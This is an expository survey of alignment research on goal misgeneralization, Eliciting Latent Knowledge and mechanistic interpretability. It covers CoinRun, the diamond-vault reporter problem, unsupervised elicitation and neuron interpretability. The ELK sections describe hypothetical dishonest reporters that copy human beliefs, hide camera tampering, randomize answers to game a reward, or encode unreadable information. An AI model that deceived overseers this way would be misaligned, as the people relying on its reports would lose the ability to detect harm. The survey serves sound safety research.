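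Goal misgeneralization can also occur without any preference for simple goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training in which only a small share α of the levels distinguish the true goal from a proxy. If the best possible return on a level is 1, an agent that pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. If α is 1%, training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore produce this agent. Their theorem shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but the paper doesn't model which goal a network will prefer.

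### More evidence instead of a stronger prior

A little evidence can be enough to change the goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

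Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a systematic way to look for such evidence, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese will then keep getting levels where the cheese is somewhere else. They prove that a policy close to optimal against an ideal adversary is also close to optimal under the true goal in any mixture of the available levels. This guarantee requires that the informative levels are available during training and have the correct reward. In grid-world tests, practical versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed.

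Another option is to keep both goals as candidates until someone can choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues ran a proprietary algorithm on unlabelled images from the new CoinRun levels, which produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at an example of each and picked the coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
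|---|---|
| Moves right without looking for the coin | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the reward that the person picked | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Standard training added less than four percentage points to that rate, and that gain may come from avoiding obstacles. Pursuing both rewards added about ten points without any human feedback. The person's choice, a single bit of information, added another six.

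## Penalties meant to select an honest reporter

Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's goal because people could see where the coin was. When people can't see what is happening, they can't make the observation that would distinguish a good candidate from a bad one. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a penalty that would select the right candidate without such an observation.

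Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor takes a video and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A complicated plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so information about the theft is somewhere in its internal state. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such information out.

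The obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answers. At least two reporters would get all of these right:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
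- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

When a picture hides the theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Both are in the candidate set after training on easy cases, and people want the translator.

Harder training cases rule out only some dishonest reporters. Someone could stage thefts that fool other people and label them correctly, which would eliminate a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that simulates the best-informed person possible would still fit those labels, and it would miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

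*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the problem. It defines an honest answer as the one the trained system considers most probable. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that is indifferent among systems that perform equally well in training may then produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of an honest one. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and a system can learn their pattern, every system with the best possible score is dishonest. These results hold even though the paper assumes that the system and people describe the world with the same variables, which removes much of the difficulty of translation.

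A penalty on how a reporter computes its answers is not indifferent in this sense, so the first theorem doesn't rule it out. The penalty must still favour the translator to select an honest reporter.

### Penalizing length and computing time

Such a penalty is multiplied by λ and added to the training loss, as in weight regularization. If the labels contain no errors, the two reporters have the same loss without the penalty, so training favors the one with the smaller penalty for any positive λ.

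Christiano and colleagues first consider penalizing complexity. The translator seems simpler, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world. But the simulator's model stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translator's definitions may keep getting longer. If a predictor represents the world as atoms, for example, the definition of "a person in the room" has to connect several levels of description.

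Suppose translation incurs a penalty of 1,000 units plus 2 for every node (variable) in the predictor's model of the world, and imitating a person incurs a fixed penalty of 50,000 units.

| Nodes in the predictor | Cost of translation | Cost of imitation | Penalty favours | Candidates left by a cap of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21,000 | 50,000 | Translation | Both |
| 24,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Neither | Both |
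| 40,000 | 81,000 | 50,000 | Imitation | Imitation only |

Above 24,500 nodes, the penalty favours imitation, and increasing λ strengthens this effect. A fixed cap on the penalised quantity can do more damage, because at 40,000 nodes it removes the translator and leaves only the wrong one of the two candidates.

The value of λ matters if the labels contain errors that the simulator copies and the translator doesn't. At 10,000 nodes, the translator's penalty before multiplying by λ is 29,000 units lower than the simulator's, so the translator has the lower total loss only if 29,000λ is greater than its extra loss from contradicting the wrong labels.

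Penalizing computing time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. If the human model is easy to reason with, the simulator's computing time is again roughly fixed and the same counterexample applies. But reasoning about the real world can be extremely hard, so a developer might choose training questions that make imitation take longer as the predictor grows. For instance, if imitation took 20,000 units of time plus 3 per node, translation would be faster at every size.

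The questions would have to be hard for the simulator but easy for the translator. Questions that require decrypting a message don't qualify, because they could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues didn't find a suitable set of questions but couldn't rule one out, and they thought this penalty was much more promising than the complexity penalty.

### Penalizing what the reporter relies on

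The predictor computes its video last, usually after it has computed the facts about the diamond. The simulator needs the video, while the translator needs only those facts. A developer could therefore penalize a reporter for relying on late steps of the predictor's computation.

In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a careful thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A dishonest reporter can stop at this point and answer "safe", while the translator has to wait. If stopping early ever saves time on the training cases, the penalty favors the dishonest reporter.

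Another proposal relies on a translator being specific to one predictor. If somebody rearranged the predictor's variables, the translator would produce nonsense, but the simulator would still work as long as it could find the video. The penalty therefore grows with the number of predictors that a reporter works with. A simulator can avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't.

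This check requires a stored description of the predictor, which is heavily penalized only if it is long. A detailed model of physics could have a few short laws and an enormous number of atoms, which would make it easy to describe but hard to translate. The penalty would then still favor the simulator over the honest reporter.

The last penalty in the 2021 report applies to inconsistencies across many inputs. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief, and some plans use the computer's memory in a way that looks harmless to people but raises the chance of camera tampering from 1% to 49%. The predictor's model includes this effect, but the human model doesn't. Under these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time.

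A person thinks tampering and a stopped thief are equally likely explanations for a diamond that looks safe. The simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time and almost never reports both, although independent reports at those rates would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a stopped thief 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, which is the rate independence implies. Penalizing the simulator's strange negative correlation would favour the translator.

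A dishonest reporter could look for such correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. This requires finding where people's predictions go wrong, which seems to mean running the full predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the human one might be able to find enough of those errors, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model. Cheating would then still take little computation, while translation took more and more. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

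### Rewarding answers that vary

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 submissions and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A proposal could win by overcoming every counterexample published so far, and the judges then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

One idea, which received only honourable mentions, was to reward reporters whose answers vary. This seems to favour honesty because a video of a safe diamond may be identical to one from a hacked camera hiding a theft. The simulator must give the same answer in both cases, while the translator gives different ones.

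A randomizing reporter defeats this reward. It infers which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and uses the predictor's internal state as a random number to choose among them. Suppose 5% of the videos that seem to show a safe diamond hide a theft, but a person would put the chance at 20%. The translator answers "stolen" for 5% of these videos and the randomizer for 20%. The variance of the answers is 0.16 for the randomizer and 0.0475 for the translator, so the randomizer earns the larger reward. Yet it misses 80% of the thefts, because its answers don't depend on where the diamond is. It still passes training, because people are confident about what happened in the training videos and that leaves it little to randomize.

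Other proposals met more elaborate counterexamples.

| Proposal | Why it might favour translation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize answers that jump when the predictor's state barely changes | A person's belief flips when a thief raises a screen just too fast for the camera, but the theft itself is hardly different | A predictor might store facts as sentences, so adding "not" is a small change that reverses the true answer |
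| Reward answers that help a second AI system | True answers contain information about the world | The reporter encodes information in answers that nobody can check |
| Compress the predictor's state, keeping only what is needed to answer questions | The compressed state may lack the details needed to work out what a person will see | The compressor simulates the person first and stores only that person's beliefs |
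| Train reporters for a series of larger and larger predictors, penalizing each change | The first reporter may be honest, and keeping it honest may take only small changes | A predictor may develop a second way of modelling the world, for which imitation is the cheaper addition |

Some of these counterexamples require stronger assumptions than others. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that the compression counterexample is computationally feasible, because the simplest version would have to list every possible world.

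### What a worst-case counterexample proves

Christiano and colleagues present their method as a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training selects a dishonest one. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely, only that it is plausible and that the reporter's answer would be clearly wrong. A successful counterexample to a penalty therefore proves that the penalty can't guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often it would fail with real predictors.

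In the illustrative case, the row with 40,000 nodes is the counterexample to the claim that the penalty always favours translation. Whether the penalty works in practice depends on how large the predictor is and how the penalty on each kind of reporter grows, which nobody has measured for a real system. Counterexamples to a list of penalties also don't show that every penalty must fail. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

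Unlikely cases matter here because Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works on today's systems could fail with little warning soon after AI surpasses people. The table shows how this could happen. A developer who tested the penalty on predictors with up to 20,000 nodes would see it work every time, but would learn little about a predictor with 40,000 without also measuring how the reporters' penalties grow.

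If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter warned of tampering. One honest reporter would then be enough to catch the tampering. This fails if training rewards the reporters for being alarming or for being different from one another. Ten independent randomizers like the one above would flag about 89% of the videos, nearly all of them wrongly. Christiano and colleagues thought the approach could plausibly work for the translation problem, but expected it to fail for large models that run their own internal search or learning.

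### Arguments and experiments from 2025 and 2026

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) defend a version of the complexity argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their proposed system records most text as "this person claimed x" and has a separate variable for whether x is true. They argue that because one fact can explain what many people say in many situations, the shortest account of the data will usually include that fact. If the variable actually stood for something other than the truth of x, it would need a longer description.

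This is plausible when people's claims track the truth. When many people share a mistake, "people believe x" explains their claims better than "x is true", so the argument depends on having other evidence, such as measurements. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a premise to test in a working system. They also acknowledge that ELK remains partly unsolved, because a network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words. Translating those beliefs would incur the largest penalty.

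*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method related to the consistency penalty. The method chooses labels that are logically consistent and that help a language model predict each label from the others. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), such methods have performed as well as training on correct labels. The same paper shows that maximizing coherence amounts to preferring labels with a short description under the pretrained model, and that this succeeds when the model's prior is close to the process that generated the data. The result therefore depends on which descriptions are already short, as it does with simplicity priors over human values. When the correct labels followed an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the 2025 method did no better than guessing.

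A method may also pick out something that the model represents more prominently than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. In some tests, the prompt also mentioned a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. One method they tested looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives confident and opposite scores to "yes" and "no" answers about the same claim. A direction for "the character agrees" can meet that requirement as well as one for "this is true".

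Performance fell most when the added feature was most prominent. With political statements, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several predictors, and combining the consistency requirement with training on easy labelled cases, but both helped only partly. These experiments show that a consistency requirement can select the wrong candidate in a real model, though they don't test the exact penalties from 2021.

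In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told the model how reliable its evaluator was, instead of adding a penalty. A 7-billion-parameter language model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned s. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and appeared in the prompt as a description of the evaluator. When the test prompt described an evaluator with s = 0, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. In three of the nine runs, however, the model kept the original model's tendency to agree.

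The Alignment Research Center considered labelling answers by the quality of the evaluator, but worried that a model might behave badly when given a label that could never have occurred in training. The arithmetic experiment is a mild test of this worry. Whenever s was below 1, the honest answer already earned more, so the training data included evaluators who rewarded the truth. In the stolen diamond case, no evaluator in training could detect the theft.

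## Ruling out explanations of a network's behaviour

Researchers can also examine a network's internal state without training a reporter to describe it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers typically look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out some task, and propose an algorithm that the circuit follows. Several algorithms usually fit the observations, so they run experiments to rule out the wrong ones.

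For example, a network might have two inputs, each 0 (off) or 1 (on). It should compute XOR, meaning that its output should be on (above 0.5) only when exactly one input is on. Unit P adds the inputs. Unit Q adds them, subtracts 0.5, and replaces a negative result with 0. The network's output is 3P − 4Q.

| Inputs that are on | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
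| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each unit takes three values, so a researcher can draw the line between "off" and "on" in two places. This allows two explanations:

- Explanation A: P detects whether at least one input is on, and Q detects whether both are. The output is on when P is on and Q is off.
- Explanation B: P detects whether both inputs are on, and Q detects whether at least one is. The output is on when Q is on and P is off.

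Explanations A and B both fit every row of the table. A researcher can choose between them with a causal intervention, by changing a value inside the network and comparing the effect with each explanation's prediction. Suppose one input is on and the researcher sets P to 2, its value when both are on. Under A, P was already on, so the output should stay on. Under B, P has just switched on, so the output should go off. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4, so it stays on, which rules out B. A passes the same test for every combination of values that P and Q can take.

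### An incomplete list of explanations

Passing these tests doesn't make A the best explanation. A third explanation, C, is that the units hold counts instead of on/off signals, and the output is a weighted difference between the counts. C predicts that the output will be exactly 4 after the intervention, while A predicts only that it will be on. A researcher whose list contained only A and B would have ended up with A. Little is lost in this case, because A is a fair summary of C, but the last explanation left on a worse list could be false.

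Ruling out explanations identifies the true one only if it was on the list of candidates and wasn't wrongly rejected. Evidence against the other candidates doesn't show that the list was complete. A researcher could also reject the true explanation because of a misleading test. For example, if two units do the same job, removing either one alone may leave the output unchanged, and the researcher could conclude that neither matters.

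The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this problem for science in general in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Scientists can compare only the theories that somebody has thought of, so the theory they choose may be "the best of a bad lot". He argued that to believe it, they need a further reason to think the list probably contains the truth. Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), argued from the history of science that such lists are often incomplete. Darwin, for example, thought the body's tissues send particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them on to offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material, an idea that also fitted the evidence of the time.

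Peter Lipton's *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993) replies to van Fraassen that scientists rank new theories using background theories, so they can rank reliably only if those background theories are mostly true. Scientists chose the background theories by the same kind of comparison, so anyone who accepts that they rank well should also accept that the theories they consider tend to include the truth. Stathis Psillos similarly argued that background knowledge narrows the options to a few serious candidates before scientists rank them. Critics of Stanford reply that science now has far more people and better methods, so past failures are a poor guide, and that successful parts of old theories often survive in new ones. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists less willing to explore unusual ideas.

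These replies help interpretability less than they help an established science, because interpretability is young and has few settled theories for ranking new explanations.

The effect of an incomplete list of explanations depends on what the missing ones predict. Suppose a researcher gives each of five explanations a probability of 10% and leaves 50% for "something else". Tests then refute four of the five, while the fifth correctly predicts every result. If the unlisted explanations would have predicted the same results, the probability of the fifth rises only to 17%. If those results had a 10% chance under the unlisted explanations, it rises to 67%. Surprising predictions can therefore support an explanation even when the list is incomplete, but nobody knows what the unlisted explanations predict until someone has thought of them.

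### Every circuit in a small network

Researchers can avoid missing explanations by studying networks so small that a computer can list every candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then applied two strategies common in interpretability research.

The circuit-first strategy finds a part of the network that does the task and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they searched for ways to label its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' values. They found 45,543 such explanations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

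The algorithm-first strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for where the network might run it. A network of this depth could express 56 different formulas for XOR, and the researchers tested two of them. They kept a proposed location only if every intervention had the effect the formula predicted. In total, 159 locations passed, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had many more explanations. These are the median numbers for networks with two hidden layers:

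| Strategy | 2 units per layer | 5 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm-first | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

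The exact counts don't mean much, because two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection with little effect, and the same formula in two places counts twice. The circuit-first search also missed explanations in which several units together act as one gate. But two different formulas passed every intervention in the same network, which is significant because interventions are the strictest test these researchers applied. The search was also exhaustive only for logic gates, so it excluded explanations like C, in which the units hold counts.

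Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation must be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For those who want a single explanation, they suggest requiring it to account for all of the network's states, justify any omissions, and pass several kinds of test. They doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, because it did not single one out in their experiments, and having one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

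The pragmatic view is reasonable as long as the remaining explanations make the same predictions in the situations that matter. A and C make the same predictions for all the ordinary inputs to the toy network. But if both inputs are 0.3, the output is 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, which is on. C predicts this, while A doesn't cover inputs that are neither on nor off. Someone who wants to know how an AI system will behave in new circumstances can't assume such differences are harmless.

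### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Several research groups have studied small networks that take two of these permutations and output the permutation that results from doing one after the other. Mathematicians understand this task completely, and researchers can test a network on all 14,400 input pairs. Even so, two groups proposed different algorithms for the same kind of network.

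*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) starts from representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns each permutation a matrix (a grid of numbers). Multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their combination. The paper proposes that the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer, which gives the right answer the highest score.

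Two patterns predicted by the algorithm explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and keeping only those patterns reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the main predicted component from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing components not needed for the algorithm made no difference. The researchers found similar results for seven groups of operations and two types of network. From this seemingly strong evidence, they concluded that all the networks used the algorithm.

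*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the setup and looked at the raw values entering each neuron. Most neurons received only a few distinct values. Suppose a neuron detects whether object 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves object 1 to some place, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on the place. The second shuffle moves whatever is in some place to place 5, and the neuron receives the opposite of that place's number. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match, which means object 1 ends up in place 5.

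The permutations that send object 1 to place 5, for example, form a coset. Checking all 25 combinations of object and place is enough to identify the answer without matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues found that most of the earlier evidence also fitted this account.

| Evidence for matrix multiplication | How Stander and colleagues explained it |
|---|---|
| Output scores follow the predicted pattern | Counting shared cosets produces the same pattern |
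| Input weights line up with particular matrix representations | Values that are constant on cosets also line up with them |
| The hidden layer contains the product of the matrices | They found no evidence of this, except for whether a permutation is odd or even |
| Removing the predicted components ruins performance | The same components do the coset calculation |

Stander and colleagues also tested their own coset account with interventions. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one input reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only the cancellation matters. A neuron in these networks normally outputs zero when its input is negative. When they replaced this rule with one that ignores the sign, the loss fell further. The coset account explains this improvement, which the matrix account doesn't predict. They concluded that they had completely reverse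 engineered the network.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both accounts had missed part of the structure. Each rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron rearranges its four corners, so either a matrix or a permutation of the corners can describe it. The researchers found sets of points like these corners in the networks' weights, with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions for the five-object task. This structure explains both earlier observations. They also proved that a neuron's input weights must come from such a set of points if they have both the matrix property and the coset property.

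It also explained why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points in a representation's set. The smallest possible set has 5 points for the more common representation and 10 for the other, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a guarantee of the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the margin by which the idealized network favours the right answer, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is 5 and the possible difference is 3, the real network must be right. If the possible difference is 6, the real network might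 be wrong. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference. For the explanation to add anything, the program must also be faster than checking every pair directly.

The researchers applied this to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
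| Coset explanation | 0% | – |
| Sets of points, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Sets of points, the 55 networks that fit | 91.7% | – |

They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, because it treats the multiplication step as a black box. That step was the main gap in the original evidence, which identified the components the network used but not how the neurons combined them. In the larger of the two main groups of neurons identified by Chughtai and colleagues, the matrix product accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in activity, and 12.1% remained unexplained. None of their tests compared the proposal with a different algorithm that would produce the same evidence.

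The interventions were also less decisive than they had seemed. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the coset account couldn't be true, and the results still appeared to support it. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them would have been strong evidence against it. Guarantees have the opposite weakness, since a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the program was too cautious in handling details the explanation left open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the coset account's score.

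Their own account is incomplete too. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. They inspected the poor cases and found that many didn't follow the proposed algorithm. A researcher who assumed that either the matrix account or the coset account must be right, and then refuted one, would have accepted an incomplete answer. Even with the third account, nearly half of these small networks lack a full explanation.

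### Days of the week in a circle

Researchers often decide what form an explanation can take before they start looking for one. Many adopt the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a single direction in its activation space. This assumption can exclude the right explanation if the network represents some concepts in another way.

Suppose a network represents the seven days as evenly spaced points on a circle. A direction pointing at Monday gives Monday a value of 1, but gives both Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, and both Thursday and Friday −0.90. Another direction may give all seven days different values, but moving forward by one day still raises the value for some days and lowers it for others. On the circle, "two days later" is always the same rotation, but no single direction turns it into a step of fixed size. A researcher who considered only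 single directions could test thousands and pick the best without considering the circle.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports such circles for days of the week and months of the year in two real language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers found them by using sparse autoencoders to search for features that don't break down into separate directions. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. Sparse autoencoders are built around single directions, but they can therefore help researchers find circles if they look for them.

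Engels and colleagues also concluded that the circles represent time as continuous, with points between two days standing for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) questioned this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Researchers had observed seven points and drawn a smooth curve through them, so the curve between the points came from the drawing method.

Gupta and colleagues found that adding a clock time to a sentence moved Llama-3.1-8B's representation of a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model completed sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing its representation towards the next or previous day barely changed the hour it predicted. A push of the same size in a different direction, derived from differences between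 early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, a hypothesis considered after a line and a continuous circle. The single-direction view still fails, because the states need two dimensions. But the result shows that replacing a restrictive assumption with a richer one can introduce a new mistake.

### Can single neurons be understood?

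The most common example of elimination in interpretability concerns individual neurons. Early researchers hoped to explain networks neuron by neuron, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Most of the field concluded that neurons were the wrong units and turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed concepts.

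There were good reasons for the standard view that a neuron contributes to several features. Superposition could explain why a neuron would respond to unrelated things, and measurements seemed to support the view. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model for interpretability on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in the image network AlexNet, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. The view was still common in 2026, when *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) described each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on context.

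A neuron's responses to unrelated concepts don't by themselves show superposition. A forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists three other possible causes. For example, a network with enough space for all its concepts could represent them along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) added another explanation. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped publish the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. He argues that a neuron grows by adding concepts related to those it already detects. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated concepts. Cammarata had described this idea in a 2021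 paper, in a subsection that he says people forgot.

He also blames flaws in the design of InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata then trained a version with later design improvements, using the same data and the same number of neurons, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons wasn't the main problem.

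His main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. This is a serious limitation, because almost any two inputs have something in common if the description is flexible enough. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars. Only testing new predictions can show whether this is a discovery or just a convenient description.

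Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does test predictions. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron in another Qwen model. Using only the description, a second AI system could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description would exclude most of it. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activity word by word. When the researchers replaced strong activations with these predicted values, they recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after disabling the neuron. They also concede that some neurons really do have unrelated roles.

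Anthropic published related results the same month in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what activates neurons and how they affect a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for a question about a password-cracking program and one about the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but in both cases the neuron made the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and the Gospel's author. Earlier methods that described neurons only by their inputs would have missed this shared effect.

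Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

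Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they examined increased loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is far too many for a person to inspect, although automated descriptions might help. Still, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders are.

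Other researchers are more sceptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's estimate could be right even if individual neurons are readable, because knowing what each neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing what billions of connections compute together.

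The two sides may both be right about different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that concepts share space in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. The argument is that sharing space everywhere would cause too much interference, and that saving space matters more in the residual stream. Turner and colleagues describe a difficulty that would remain even if this were right. Because everything passes through the residual stream, two units that never work together can still appear strongly connected, so a researcher who understood every neuron could still be wrong about the circuits that link them.

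## Checking that the true objective is still among the candidates

Researchers who narrow a set of candidate objectives usually don't know the true one, so they can't look for it in the set. The most direct solution is a planted-truth test. One researcher builds a system with a chosen objective, and a second, who doesn't know the choice, applies the narrowing method. They then check whether the planted objective, or an equivalent one, is still in the set. Examples of planted truths include the toxicity classifier in the failure-aware IRL experiments and the known features used to show the effects of a low L0 in sparse autoencoders.

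A method that eliminates nothing always passes this test, so the researchers also need to report the size of the final set. They should also include planted cases that could violate the method's assumptions. If they simulate Boltzmann-rational people and then test a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality, the true reward will nearly always survive, but they will learn little about how the method handles real people.

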